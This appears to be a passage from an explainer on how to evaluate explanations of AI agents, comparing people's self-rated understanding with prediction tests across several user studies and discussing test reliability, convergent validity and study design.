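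#### Did the best-rated explanation work best?

The training video ranked first in both accuracy and ratings, but the reward forecast ranked second in accuracy and last on all three overall ratings. The forecast was the most technical explanation, and people had to know what a reward was to understand it.

This mismatch casts less doubt on the ratings than it seems to. Excluding the goal that the minus sign revealed, accuracy with the reward forecast was only slightly above chance, so people who said the forecast had not helped them much were judging it fairly.

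The results for the next-action sentence are a better reason to distrust ratings. People rated it almost as helpful for understanding the goal as the training video (3.50 against 3.56), but they were right about half as often with it. A researcher who had only the ratings would have concluded that the two worked equally well.

### When the explanations are wrong

People can't usually check whether an explanation describes the system correctly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how an explanation's correctness affects participants' accuracy and ratings. They used a simulated classifier instead of an RL agent, which let them control exactly how correct each explanation was.

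The classifier sorted wiggly curves into two classes. Each curve had a short stretch containing an extra peak (class A) or valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map highlighted part of the curve. For one group of participants, the highlighted part matched the important stretch, apart from some added noise. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Even a correct heat map showed people only where to look, not which class the curve was in.

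The 200 participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it. Afterwards they rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and described the classifier's rule in their own words.

| Overlap | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
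| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Ratings were generally better for more correct explanations, so comparing ratings between groups would have ranked the explanations roughly correctly. But as the explanations got worse, ratings fell less steeply than accuracy. In the group with fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the two groups with the worst heat maps, 40% and 37% still agreed, although these groups predicted the classifier's output barely better than a coin toss would.

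Among individuals, the five ratings correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83 on average across the groups) but only weakly with accuracy (at most .24). People seem to have formed one general impression of the explanations, which had little to do with how well they could use them.

The correlation between ratings and accuracy differed from the average in some groups. It was .28 to .43 with fully correct heat maps, but mostly close to zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues also split the group with correct heat maps at 80% accuracy. The correlations were .21 to .33 for the 23 people at or above that level and −.15 to .10 for the 28 below it. This is weak evidence because both subgroups are small and splitting people by their scores reduces the variation within each. If the pattern holds, ratings are least useful for people who haven't understood, and these are the people a researcher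 most needs to identify.

Accurate predictions did not guarantee an accurate description either. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve, and 2 named no pattern. Some of the 11 who did not name the right rule may have known it but struggled to put it into words. When one of the nine who named a wrong rule said they understood the AI, a researcher would have judged that claim right based on their predictions but wrong based on their description.

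### Explanations that contain nothing

A stricter test of satisfaction ratings is to give some people an explanation with no useful content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) did this in *Beyond Satisfaction* with 189 Americans, who had to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension.

In ten practice scenarios, all participants saw the correct filing ages after answering. One group of 63 saw only these ages. Another also got empty explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The third got useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then did ten test scenarios without explanations.

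The useful explanations led to an average test error of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the empty ones (p = .0025) and 2.87 for none (p = .073). The empty explanations did not help. The group with useful explanations also earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. The evidence that useful explanations beat empty ones is therefore strong, but the evidence that they beat no explanation depends partly on which score a researcher uses.

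Shymanski and colleagues tested whether people were equally satisfied with the agent when its explanations were useful and when they were empty. They found that any difference was probably smaller than half a point on a seven-point scale (p = .048). People also rated statements about whether the explanations had given them insight. Useful explanations may have had a small advantage on these ratings, but the researchers could neither confirm a difference (p = .091) nor rule one out.

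Ratings matched accuracy better when people were compared with one another. Those who said the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors on the test (r = −.39), as did those who said the explanations had given them insight (r = −.32). Satisfaction with the agent was unrelated to error (r = −.07).

The order of events may explain much of these correlations. Participants saw their error and bonus after each test scenario and gave their ratings only at the end. By then, someone who had earned very little had good reason to say that the practice had not prepared them well, and could have been reporting their results instead of judging their own understanding.

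This study tested knowledge of pension rules more than knowledge of an agent's policy, so its results don't transfer directly to RL. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), by the same researchers, applied the method to chess puzzles. Useful explanations again improved people's scores, but their ratings didn't differ significantly.

### RL studies with both a test and a rating

Several studies of RL agents measured both self-reported understanding and accuracy. One is *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which built on the causal explanations from the StarCraft II experiment. Its explanations also named a later action that the current one would make possible, such as an attack after training soldiers. Ninety people each saw three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation, or none, in each.

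In one scenario, participants worked with the agent by choosing the action that would help it most. They chose correctly 81% of the time with the new explanations and 50% with the older causal ones. They also gave the new explanations the top mark for understanding more often (42% against 19%). In the other two scenarios, participants did not predict significantly better with the new explanations, and their ratings were similar for both types, except that the new explanations were rated higher for detail in one scenario.

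This table shows whether each study's test and ratings favoured the same explanation:

| Study | Best on the test | Best on the ratings | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, 81 people | Explanations that named what drew or repelled the agent: 86% of people got both predictions right, against 55% to 67% in other groups | The same explanations, on everything except trust | Yes |
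| *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 90 people | The new explanations, but clearly ahead of causal ones only in the cooperative scenario | The new explanations, mainly in the same scenario | Yes |
| *RACCER*, 121 people | The new counterfactuals for prediction; neither kind for choosing between agents | The new counterfactuals for usefulness, detail and completeness; neither kind for trustworthiness or reliability | Partly |
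| Causal explanations in StarCraft II, 120 people | Causal explanations | Causal explanations for completeness, detail and satisfaction; no clear winner for felt understanding or trust | Partly |
| Amitai and colleagues, 115 and 49 people | Videos of the road not taken, together with reward bars | The videos alone, which 28 of 49 people ranked first; 26 ranked the combination last | No |

The explanation people rate highest is therefore often the one that works best, but some of these agreements could easily be luck. When a study compares two explanations, as *RACCER* did, the test and the ratings will favour the same one half the time even if they are unrelated. The advantage in accuracy was also uncertain in some cases. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, the new explanations were significantly better than no explanation but not significantly better than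 the other two kinds.

In that study, 89% of the people who described their explanation as useful also got both predictions right. This is weak evidence that individuals can judge their own understanding, because it mixes differences between groups with differences between people in the same group. The group given the new explanations contained most of the people who found their explanation useful and also had the most right answers, so the two could be linked even if nobody within any group could tell how well they were doing.

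In Amitai and colleagues' study, participants tried all three explanations before ranking them, yet they preferred the videos alone, which had led to the fewest right answers. One participant called the combination "too confusing for me". In the researchers' other experiment, the group that saw only summary videos was the least accurate and the most satisfied on average (5.4 out of 7), but the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

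The participants may have preferred explanations that took less effort, and weren't necessarily mistaken about how much they understood. A ranking of explanations reflects effort as well as perceived understanding, and an explanation that people have to work at can teach them more.

### Why people misjudge their understanding

#### The illusion of explanatory depth

The best-known explanation is the "illusion of explanatory depth", which psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises their work as showing that people feel they know how things such as bicycles and zips work until they have to explain them in detail, and then their confidence drops sharply.

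An agent can easily produce the same illusion. Someone who has watched Ms. Pacman clear half a maze may feel that "it goes for the dots" explains its behaviour. The gap in their understanding appears only when a researcher asks which way the agent will turn if a ghost is between it and the nearest dot.

In 2021, Chromik and colleagues tested whether people's self-reported understanding of explainable AI was accurate. According to Shymanski and colleagues, people felt they understood a system after seeing explanations of individual decisions, though these explanations weren't enough to understand it as a whole. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test. A study that collects ratings before the test may therefore get higher ratings than one that collects them afterwards, even if the participants know the same things.

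*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a study of explainer videos, names two possible causes of overestimated understanding besides the illusion of explanatory depth. One is the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject also lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. The other is the shallowing hypothesis, which in this setting means that people process easy-to-watch material less deeply. How these mechanisms work together is still unclear.

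#### Fluency

People can wrongly believe they understand something because its explanation was easy to follow. *Irresponsible Counselors* discusses this problem in advice from large language models. The advice sounds confident, arranges reasons in a neat chain and uses examples close to the reader's own life, so the reader feels that the matter is clear and sees less need to check it.

Ease of reading could explain the ratings of the next-action sentence in the Ms. Pacman study. A sentence that says the agent will move left is easy to understand, and people may have felt that they also understood the agent's goal, which the sentence didn't mention. The reward forecast contained more information about the goal but was harder to read, and it got the lowest ratings.

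*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that adding more material may only make a system seem more trustworthy, without improving people's understanding or performance.

#### Missing feedback

People can't correct their confidence if they never find out they were wrong. The published procedure for the Ms. Pacman study doesn't include telling participants whether they had identified the right goal. Someone who misread the first saliency map could therefore misread the next three in the same way and become more confident in the mistake. In the Social Security study, where people saw their errors, two of the three ratings correlated moderately with accuracy.

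Feedback doesn't always help, because people may explain it away. Mueller and colleagues describe research on "knowledge shields", arguments learners use to protect an oversimplified belief from contrary evidence. A person who thinks the tank agent protects its friends could decide that the agent ignored a threatened city because it was planning a better rescue.

#### When understanding lowers the rating

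Self-ratings can also be too low. In *Better Together?* (2024), novices rated their understanding of an AI system before and after seeing explanations of it. Most gave the same rating both times, but they said in conversation that they understood it better afterward.

Participants in the *Better Together?* study changed what they meant by a good understanding. At first they judged themselves against a short introduction to the system. They then saw from the explanations how much more there was to know, and realised they would not have time to look at all of it. The paper also cites earlier research in which detailed explanations of a system's inner workings improved people's measured understanding but lowered their ratings of their own understanding.

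A flat or falling rating is therefore poor evidence that an explanation failed. Researchers could avoid some of this problem by asking a more specific question, such as how many of the agent's next ten moves a participant expects to predict correctly, so that the standard stays the same before and after the explanation.

### How short tests weaken correlations

A low correlation between ratings and accuracy may also result from the test itself. If a test has only a few questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, so the correlation can be low even when people judge their own understanding perfectly.

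The attenuation formula shows how much this matters:

$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{rating}}\,\rho_{\text{test}}}$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that researchers would find with perfect measures, and each ρ is the reliability of a measure, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Suppose the true correlation is .50, the rating has a reliability of .80 and the test has a reliability of .35. The researchers should expect to observe:

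$0.50\times\sqrt{0.80\times0.35}\approx0.26$

They might call this a weak relationship even though the real one is twice as strong.

The Ms. Pacman test was about this unreliable, or worse. The reliability of a right-or-wrong test can be estimated from how widely people's scores vary, using the Kuder–Richardson formula 21:

$\rho_{\text{test}}\approx\dfrac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\dfrac{M(k-M)}{k\,s^2}\right)$

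In this formula, *k* is the number of questions, *M* is the average number of correct answers and *s*² is the variance of people's scores. If the scores vary no more than they would by chance, the reliability is about zero. The formula treats all questions as equally hard, so it tends to underestimate reliability slightly.

The published counts give a reliability of about .35 for the four questions with the training video, and estimates close to zero or negative for the other three explanations. Nearly everyone scored close to chance with those three, so there were hardly any real differences in understanding for a rating to reflect. Combining all 16 questions doesn't improve reliability much. Participants got between 1 and 9 right, which is roughly the range that luck would produce among 100 people of equal ability.

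Some of the differences between participants must have been real, or accuracy would not have been related to the time they spent. But the study can't show that people are bad at judging whether they understand an agent better than others do. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that four questions per explanation is relatively little data.

The same problem affects confidence in single answers. Suppose someone is 75% sure of half their answers and 25% sure of the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Their confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its correlation with being right is .50, because whether each answer is right still depends partly on chance. The correlation of .11 for the training video therefore shouldn't be judged against 1, though it is low even compared with .50.

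Attenuation explains less of Baer and colleagues' results, because their test had 20 questions:

| Overlap | Estimated reliability of the test | Correlation of ratings with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .85 | .28 to .43 |
| 85% | .67 | Mostly near zero |
| 70% | .29 | Near zero |
| 55% | .21 | Mostly near zero |

In the two groups with the worst heat maps, the low reliability would have hidden much of any relationship. In the group with 85% overlap, unreliability should have reduced correlations of .28 to .43 only slightly, to about .25 to .38. Something else may have weakened the link there, such as people feeling they understood a heat map that was slightly wrong. But with 51 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about .27, so this group's results could also be due to chance.

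People rated the training video and the next-action sentence almost equally for understanding, but their accuracy with the two differed by 24 points. Attenuation does not explain this kind of mismatch between explanations. The accuracy gap is solid because it comes from 400 answers with each explanation, and luck largely cancels out in a group's average. A longer test would not change how similarly people rated the two.

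A longer test would improve the comparison between people. If Towers and colleagues tested fewer explanations and asked 12 questions about the training video instead of four, as they suggest, the test's reliability should rise from about .35 to .62. A true correlation of .50 would then appear as about .35. A longer test would help much less with the other explanations unless people first learned enough from them to do better than guessing.

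## Whether the tests of understanding agree with one another

Comparing ratings with test scores makes sense only if the tests measure understanding. Researchers can check this by giving the same people two tests. If both measure the same thing, people who do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity.

A low correlation may mean that one of the tests measures something else, or only that both are unreliable. Two tests that each have a reliability of .35 should, by the attenuation formula, correlate at only about .35 even if they measure the same ability.

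A high correlation between tests can also mislead, because participants who pay more attention may score higher on all of them. Researchers can check for this by also testing something different, such as how well participants remember the clips they watched. If prediction scores correlate as strongly with memory scores as with scores for describing the agent, all three may mostly reflect attention.

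### Whether understanding is one thing

Two good tests can also disagree because they measure different abilities. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue that researchers should treat understanding an AI system as a bundle of abilities. They list six, which this table applies to the tank agent:

| Ability | Example | Closest test |
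|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Reading a reward bar as a forecast of the score | A quiz about the explanation |
| Assessing | Judging that an attack was a mistake | Finding faults |
| Predicting | Saying which object the agent will attack | Next-action prediction |
| Intervening | Changing the map so that it attacks something else | Counterfactual questions |
| Explaining | Describing what its choice depends on | A written description |
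| Designing | Specifying the parts of a system that would do the same job | None in common use |

Speith and colleagues rank these roughly from least to most demanding, with intervening and explaining on the same level, but they allow for exceptions. For example, someone may be able to explain how a system reached its output without knowing enough about the subject to judge whether the output was good.

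Each ability also applies to a particular aspect of the agent, so a person might be able to predict its next action but not its behaviour over a whole game. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) raises the similar possibility that explanations of single decisions and simplified models of a whole system lead to different types of understanding.

One objection to this account is that people can understand something without having the abilities, for example because they struggle to put it into words. Another is that people can seem to have the abilities without understanding, by repeating a memorised explanation or making a lucky guess. Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture all of understanding, but think they capture enough to be useful. They reply to the second objection that parroting and lucky guesses don't really count as explaining and predicting.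 Researchers can detect both by asking people to rephrase an explanation or to make predictions for a range of cases.

That reply doesn't cover people who predict reliably for the wrong reason. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) turns the account into a definition, under which a person understands something if and only if they have at least one of the relevant abilities. People can easily predict an agent well without knowing anything about it, and by this definition they would understand it.

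### Predicting what one would do oneself

Suppose Carla knows the rules of a game but nothing about the agent. In each of 20 test situations, she predicts that the agent will do what she would do. If she and the agent would make the same choice in 16 of them, she scores 80%.

David has watched the agent closely and also scores 80%, but he gets different questions right:

| | Agent chooses as a person would | Agent chooses differently | Total |
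|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% |
| David | 13 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 80% |

If the test had 10 situations of each kind, Carla would score 50%. David, with about the same success rates as before, would still get about 16 of the 20 right.

About half the situations in a test should therefore be ones in which the agent and a person would choose differently, such as those where the tank agent ignores an enemy tank. With too few of these, people could score well by predicting what they would do themselves. If the test contained nothing else and there were only two possible actions, someone could get every question right by always predicting the opposite of their own choice. Researchers can find both kinds of situation by asking people who have never seen the agent what they would do.

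A balanced test will underestimate how often Carla would be right in ordinary use, where the agent usually acts as she would. Researchers should report results separately for situations where the agent acts as the user would and situations where it doesn't, since a user may care about the overall success rate but be in most danger when the agent does something unexpected.

### Copying examples or working out the goal

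People who have watched an agent can also predict its actions without knowing its goal, by remembering what it did in similar situations. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested whether people do this or infer the agent's goal.

The 147 participants studied examples of an agent's choices, predicted nine more with the examples still on screen, and then described how they made their predictions. About half saw an agent choosing between four treatments for a simulated HIV patient, based on six measurements shown as bars. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs. The other participants saw an agent moving around a grid of coloured squares, where each colour had a different reward.

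In the medical task, 78% of people described matching new cases to the examples, and only one person described working out what a treatment was for. People did better when a program had chosen the examples to suit copying (45% correct) than when it had chosen them to reveal the agent's rewards (33%). Guessing would give 25% correct.

On the grid, 20 people described working out a goal. One wrote that "the computer seems to be always working towards a blue square". The 20 got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. Guessing would give 20%. The overall average was about 38%, so the remaining people, whose descriptions were too vague to classify, must also have averaged about 27%.

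The people who could describe a goal were also the best at predicting, which is some evidence of convergent validity. But the two abilities may not be directly connected, since careful participants might both predict better and write clearer descriptions. In the medical task, almost nobody mentioned a goal, yet people still predicted better than chance. Prediction scores there measured something closer to skill at matching cases.

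Copying from examples works best when the test resembles them. A test meant to measure knowledge of the agent's goal should therefore include situations unlike any that participants have seen. If their accuracy falls sharply in those situations, they were probably relying on the examples.

### Knowing the rule but missing the answer

A person can also know something true about an agent and still predict its actions badly. Suppose a tank-game test has 20 maps, each with two enemy forts and no other enemies. On eight maps one fort is larger, and the agent attacks it. On the other 12 the forts are the same size, and the agent's choice depends on small differences in its Q-values. Someone who knows only that the agent attacks enemies will get about 10 maps right. Someone who also knows that it prefers larger forts will get all eight maps with a larger fort right and about half of the rest, for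 a total of about 14, which is only about four more.

Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing situations where the agent's best action has a much higher Q-value than its second-best. The most useful questions are about situations where this gap is large and the agent's choice surprises people.

Overload at the moment of choice can also hide what people know, as it may have done in the tank game.

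Research on image classifiers has produced similar results. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that saliency maps helped people learn some of the image features a classifier was sensitive to, but did very little to help them predict its output for new images. Someone who knows that a classifier responds to wheels, for example, may still not know how strongly it responds to them or what else it takes into account.

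The curve-sorting experiment by Baer and colleagues allows a direct comparison of two tests in the same people. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heat maps, 14 named the classifier's rule, and 12 of those 14 also predicted at least 80% of its outputs. Of the 37 who did not name the rule, 11 predicted that many. These counts imply a correlation of about .50 between the two tests. The highest possible correlation was .68, because more people predicted well (23) than named the rule (14).

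The two tests therefore agreed fairly well, although some people who predicted accurately had described the wrong rule. When the heat maps were slightly wrong, 17 people named the right rule but only 8 of them predicted well. The other 9 may have known what to look for but looked in the wrong place. Some may also have understood less than they appeared to, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as naming the rule.

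### Controlling a system without being able to describe it

*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) provides the classic evidence that how well people perform a task can differ from how well they describe it. In three experiments, people learned to control simple computer-simulated systems and then answered written questions about them. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also talked through what they were doing. Talking without instruction had no effect on either.

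One of these systems was a sugar factory, which Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, describe in detail. The participant chooses how many workers to hire and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. The factory follows a rule that participants don't see:

$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1}$

*P* is output in thousands of tons and *W* is the number of workers in hundreds, both limited to values from 1 to 12. If the last output was 5,000 tons and the participant hires 800 workers, the next output is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also raises or lowers the output by 1,000 tons.

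In Berry and Broadbent's data, people who controlled the factory better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Nine of the ten correlations were negative, although only one was significant by itself. Some psychologists took this as a sign that people have two separate ways of learning, one of which they can't put into words.

Buchner and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. Someone who gets output to 9,000 tons can roughly hold it there by keeping 900 workers, so they never find out what 300 would do. The questions covered all of the factory's behaviour, and someone who keeps missing the target sees much more of it.

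The researchers tested this on 38 students. In the second half of the task, students who hit the target more often tended to have seen fewer different changes in output (r = −.40), and those who had seen more changes tended to answer more questions correctly (r = .37). But overall, how often students hit the target was almost unrelated to how many questions they answered correctly (r = −.10). The researchers found a strong negative relationship (−.73) only after separating out ten people, most of whom had done very well or very badly on both measures. They used the same two scores to form the groups, so the grouping may have produced some of that correlation.

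Their second experiment, with 81 students, complicates the explanation, because seeing more of the factory's behaviour was evidently not enough for students to learn more. Those who had to reach a new target in each round saw more of its behaviour than those with a fixed target, but they answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 of 24, against 9.7). Guessing would have given nearly 6 correct answers.

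The sampling problem also applies to RL agents, though they are a different kind of system. A person who works smoothly with an agent may rarely see it fail, and could then do worse on questions about its failures than someone who kept getting in its way. Researchers who compare participants' teamwork with their answers to questions should record which situations each participant saw, or show everyone the same ones.

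### Comparing a prediction test with a real decision

Most users want an explanation to help them do something, so a test of understanding is more useful if its results carry over to real tasks. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined whether such results carry over, using a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. The AI was not an RL agent, and the researchers decided in advance which of its 24 judgements would be wrong.

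Two experiments compared two kinds of explanation. One kind showed four plates of food that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true answer and an explanation, then predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 received the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 received recommendations alone, and 18 received no help.

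| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct overall | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: correct when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Predicting the AI: people who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Own decision: people who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

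Buçinca and colleagues found no difference between the explanations on the prediction test, but when people made their own decisions, explanations that showed similar plates helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes (p = .01). Preferences reversed between the two tasks, and in the decision task most people preferred the explanation that helped them catch fewer mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

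They suggest that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decisions can save effort by accepting the recommendation. When they asked 11 other people to think aloud during the real task, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction test. Thinking aloud may have made these people study the explanations more carefully, but they were mostly graduate students and may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

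But the prediction test was probably a poor one. The AI erred on 6 of the 24 plates. If its decision was wrong on all six, someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored 75%, more than the 64% that participants scored. Results from a better prediction test might have matched those from the real task more closely. The experiments also used different people for each task, so they can't show whether people who predict the AI well also make better decisions.

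### Three ways to judge a saliency map

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, tests and mathematical metrics. A program calculates the metrics without involving people. One metric measures how quickly a classifier loses confidence as the program blacks out the pixels that the map marks as important.

In the study, 166 graduates in information technology each saw one of three kinds of saliency map for an image classifier. For each of 12 image categories, they looked at three maps of that kind, estimated how often the classifier was right, and predicted whether it would classify each of six more images correctly. They rated their satisfaction and trust at the end.

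| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which it did best, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than the other two methods, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Guided Backpropagation did best on the most metrics.

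The two tests of people's abilities ranked the methods in the same order, which is mildly encouraging, though participants had the same maps in front of them for both. The ratings failed to separate the three methods, rather than favouring a different one. The differences in ability were small, so the ratings would have had to be very sensitive to detect them.

The metrics disagreed. Guided Backpropagation scored best of the three methods on two of the metrics meant to measure how faithfully a map reflects the classifier, and worst on the third. On several metrics, maps with better scores led to less accurate estimates by people. A researcher could not have used these metrics to predict which map would help people most.

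### A set of measures for one question

Different tests can give different answers, so a study should start from what its users need to do. Suppose researchers want to know whether reward bars help people learn when to take over from an agent driving on a simulated highway. Two groups watch the same drives, but only one group sees reward bars. Neither group sees them during the tests.

| Order | Measure | Reason for including it |
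|---|---|---|
| Before watching | Participants say what they would do in 16 situations | Shows which predictions they could later get right by choosing for themselves |
| 1 | In 20 new clips, they decide whether to take over; in half, the agent would crash if left alone | The main measure, because it is closest to the study's question; it comes first so that the other tests can't affect it |
| 2 | They describe how the agent drives | Can reveal false beliefs nobody expected; it comes before the multiple-choice questions, which might suggest answers |
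| 3 | They predict the agent's action in the original 16 situations, half of which it handles differently from most people | Shows whether bad takeover decisions come from not knowing what the agent will do |
| 4 | They see pairs of short drives and say which would earn the agent more reward | Tests knowledge of its priorities, which the bars are supposed to teach |
| 5 | They estimate how many of their predictions were right | Measures overconfidence, not understanding |

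The researchers should score needless takeovers as well as missed crashes, so that someone who always takes over gets only 50%. They should check the descriptions against what the agent does in many simulated drives.

Disagreements between these measures would help show what people learned from the bars. If the bars improved people's answers about priorities but not their takeovers, people would have learned something true that didn't help them act. If the bars improved only takeovers, people might have learned a warning sign, such as a lane change in heavy traffic, without learning why the agent takes the risk. The researchers could also correlate the tests within each group to see whether the same people did well on several of them.

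The main objection to using so many measures is that people get tired. This session could easily take an hour, and careless answers near the end would make the later tests look less related to the earlier ones than they are. Varying the order of the third and fourth tests between participants would at least keep fatigue from always affecting the same one more. If the session is too long, the researchers should drop a secondary measure before they shorten the main one, because shortening a test makes it less reliable.

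More measures also create more chances of a false positive, as in the board-game study. With five measures, requiring p < .01 for each would keep the overall risk to about 5%, but the study would need roughly 50% more participants to be as likely to detect a real effect. A study needs fewer participants if it names the takeover test as the main measure before collecting data and treats surprising results on the other measures as tentative until a new study checks them.
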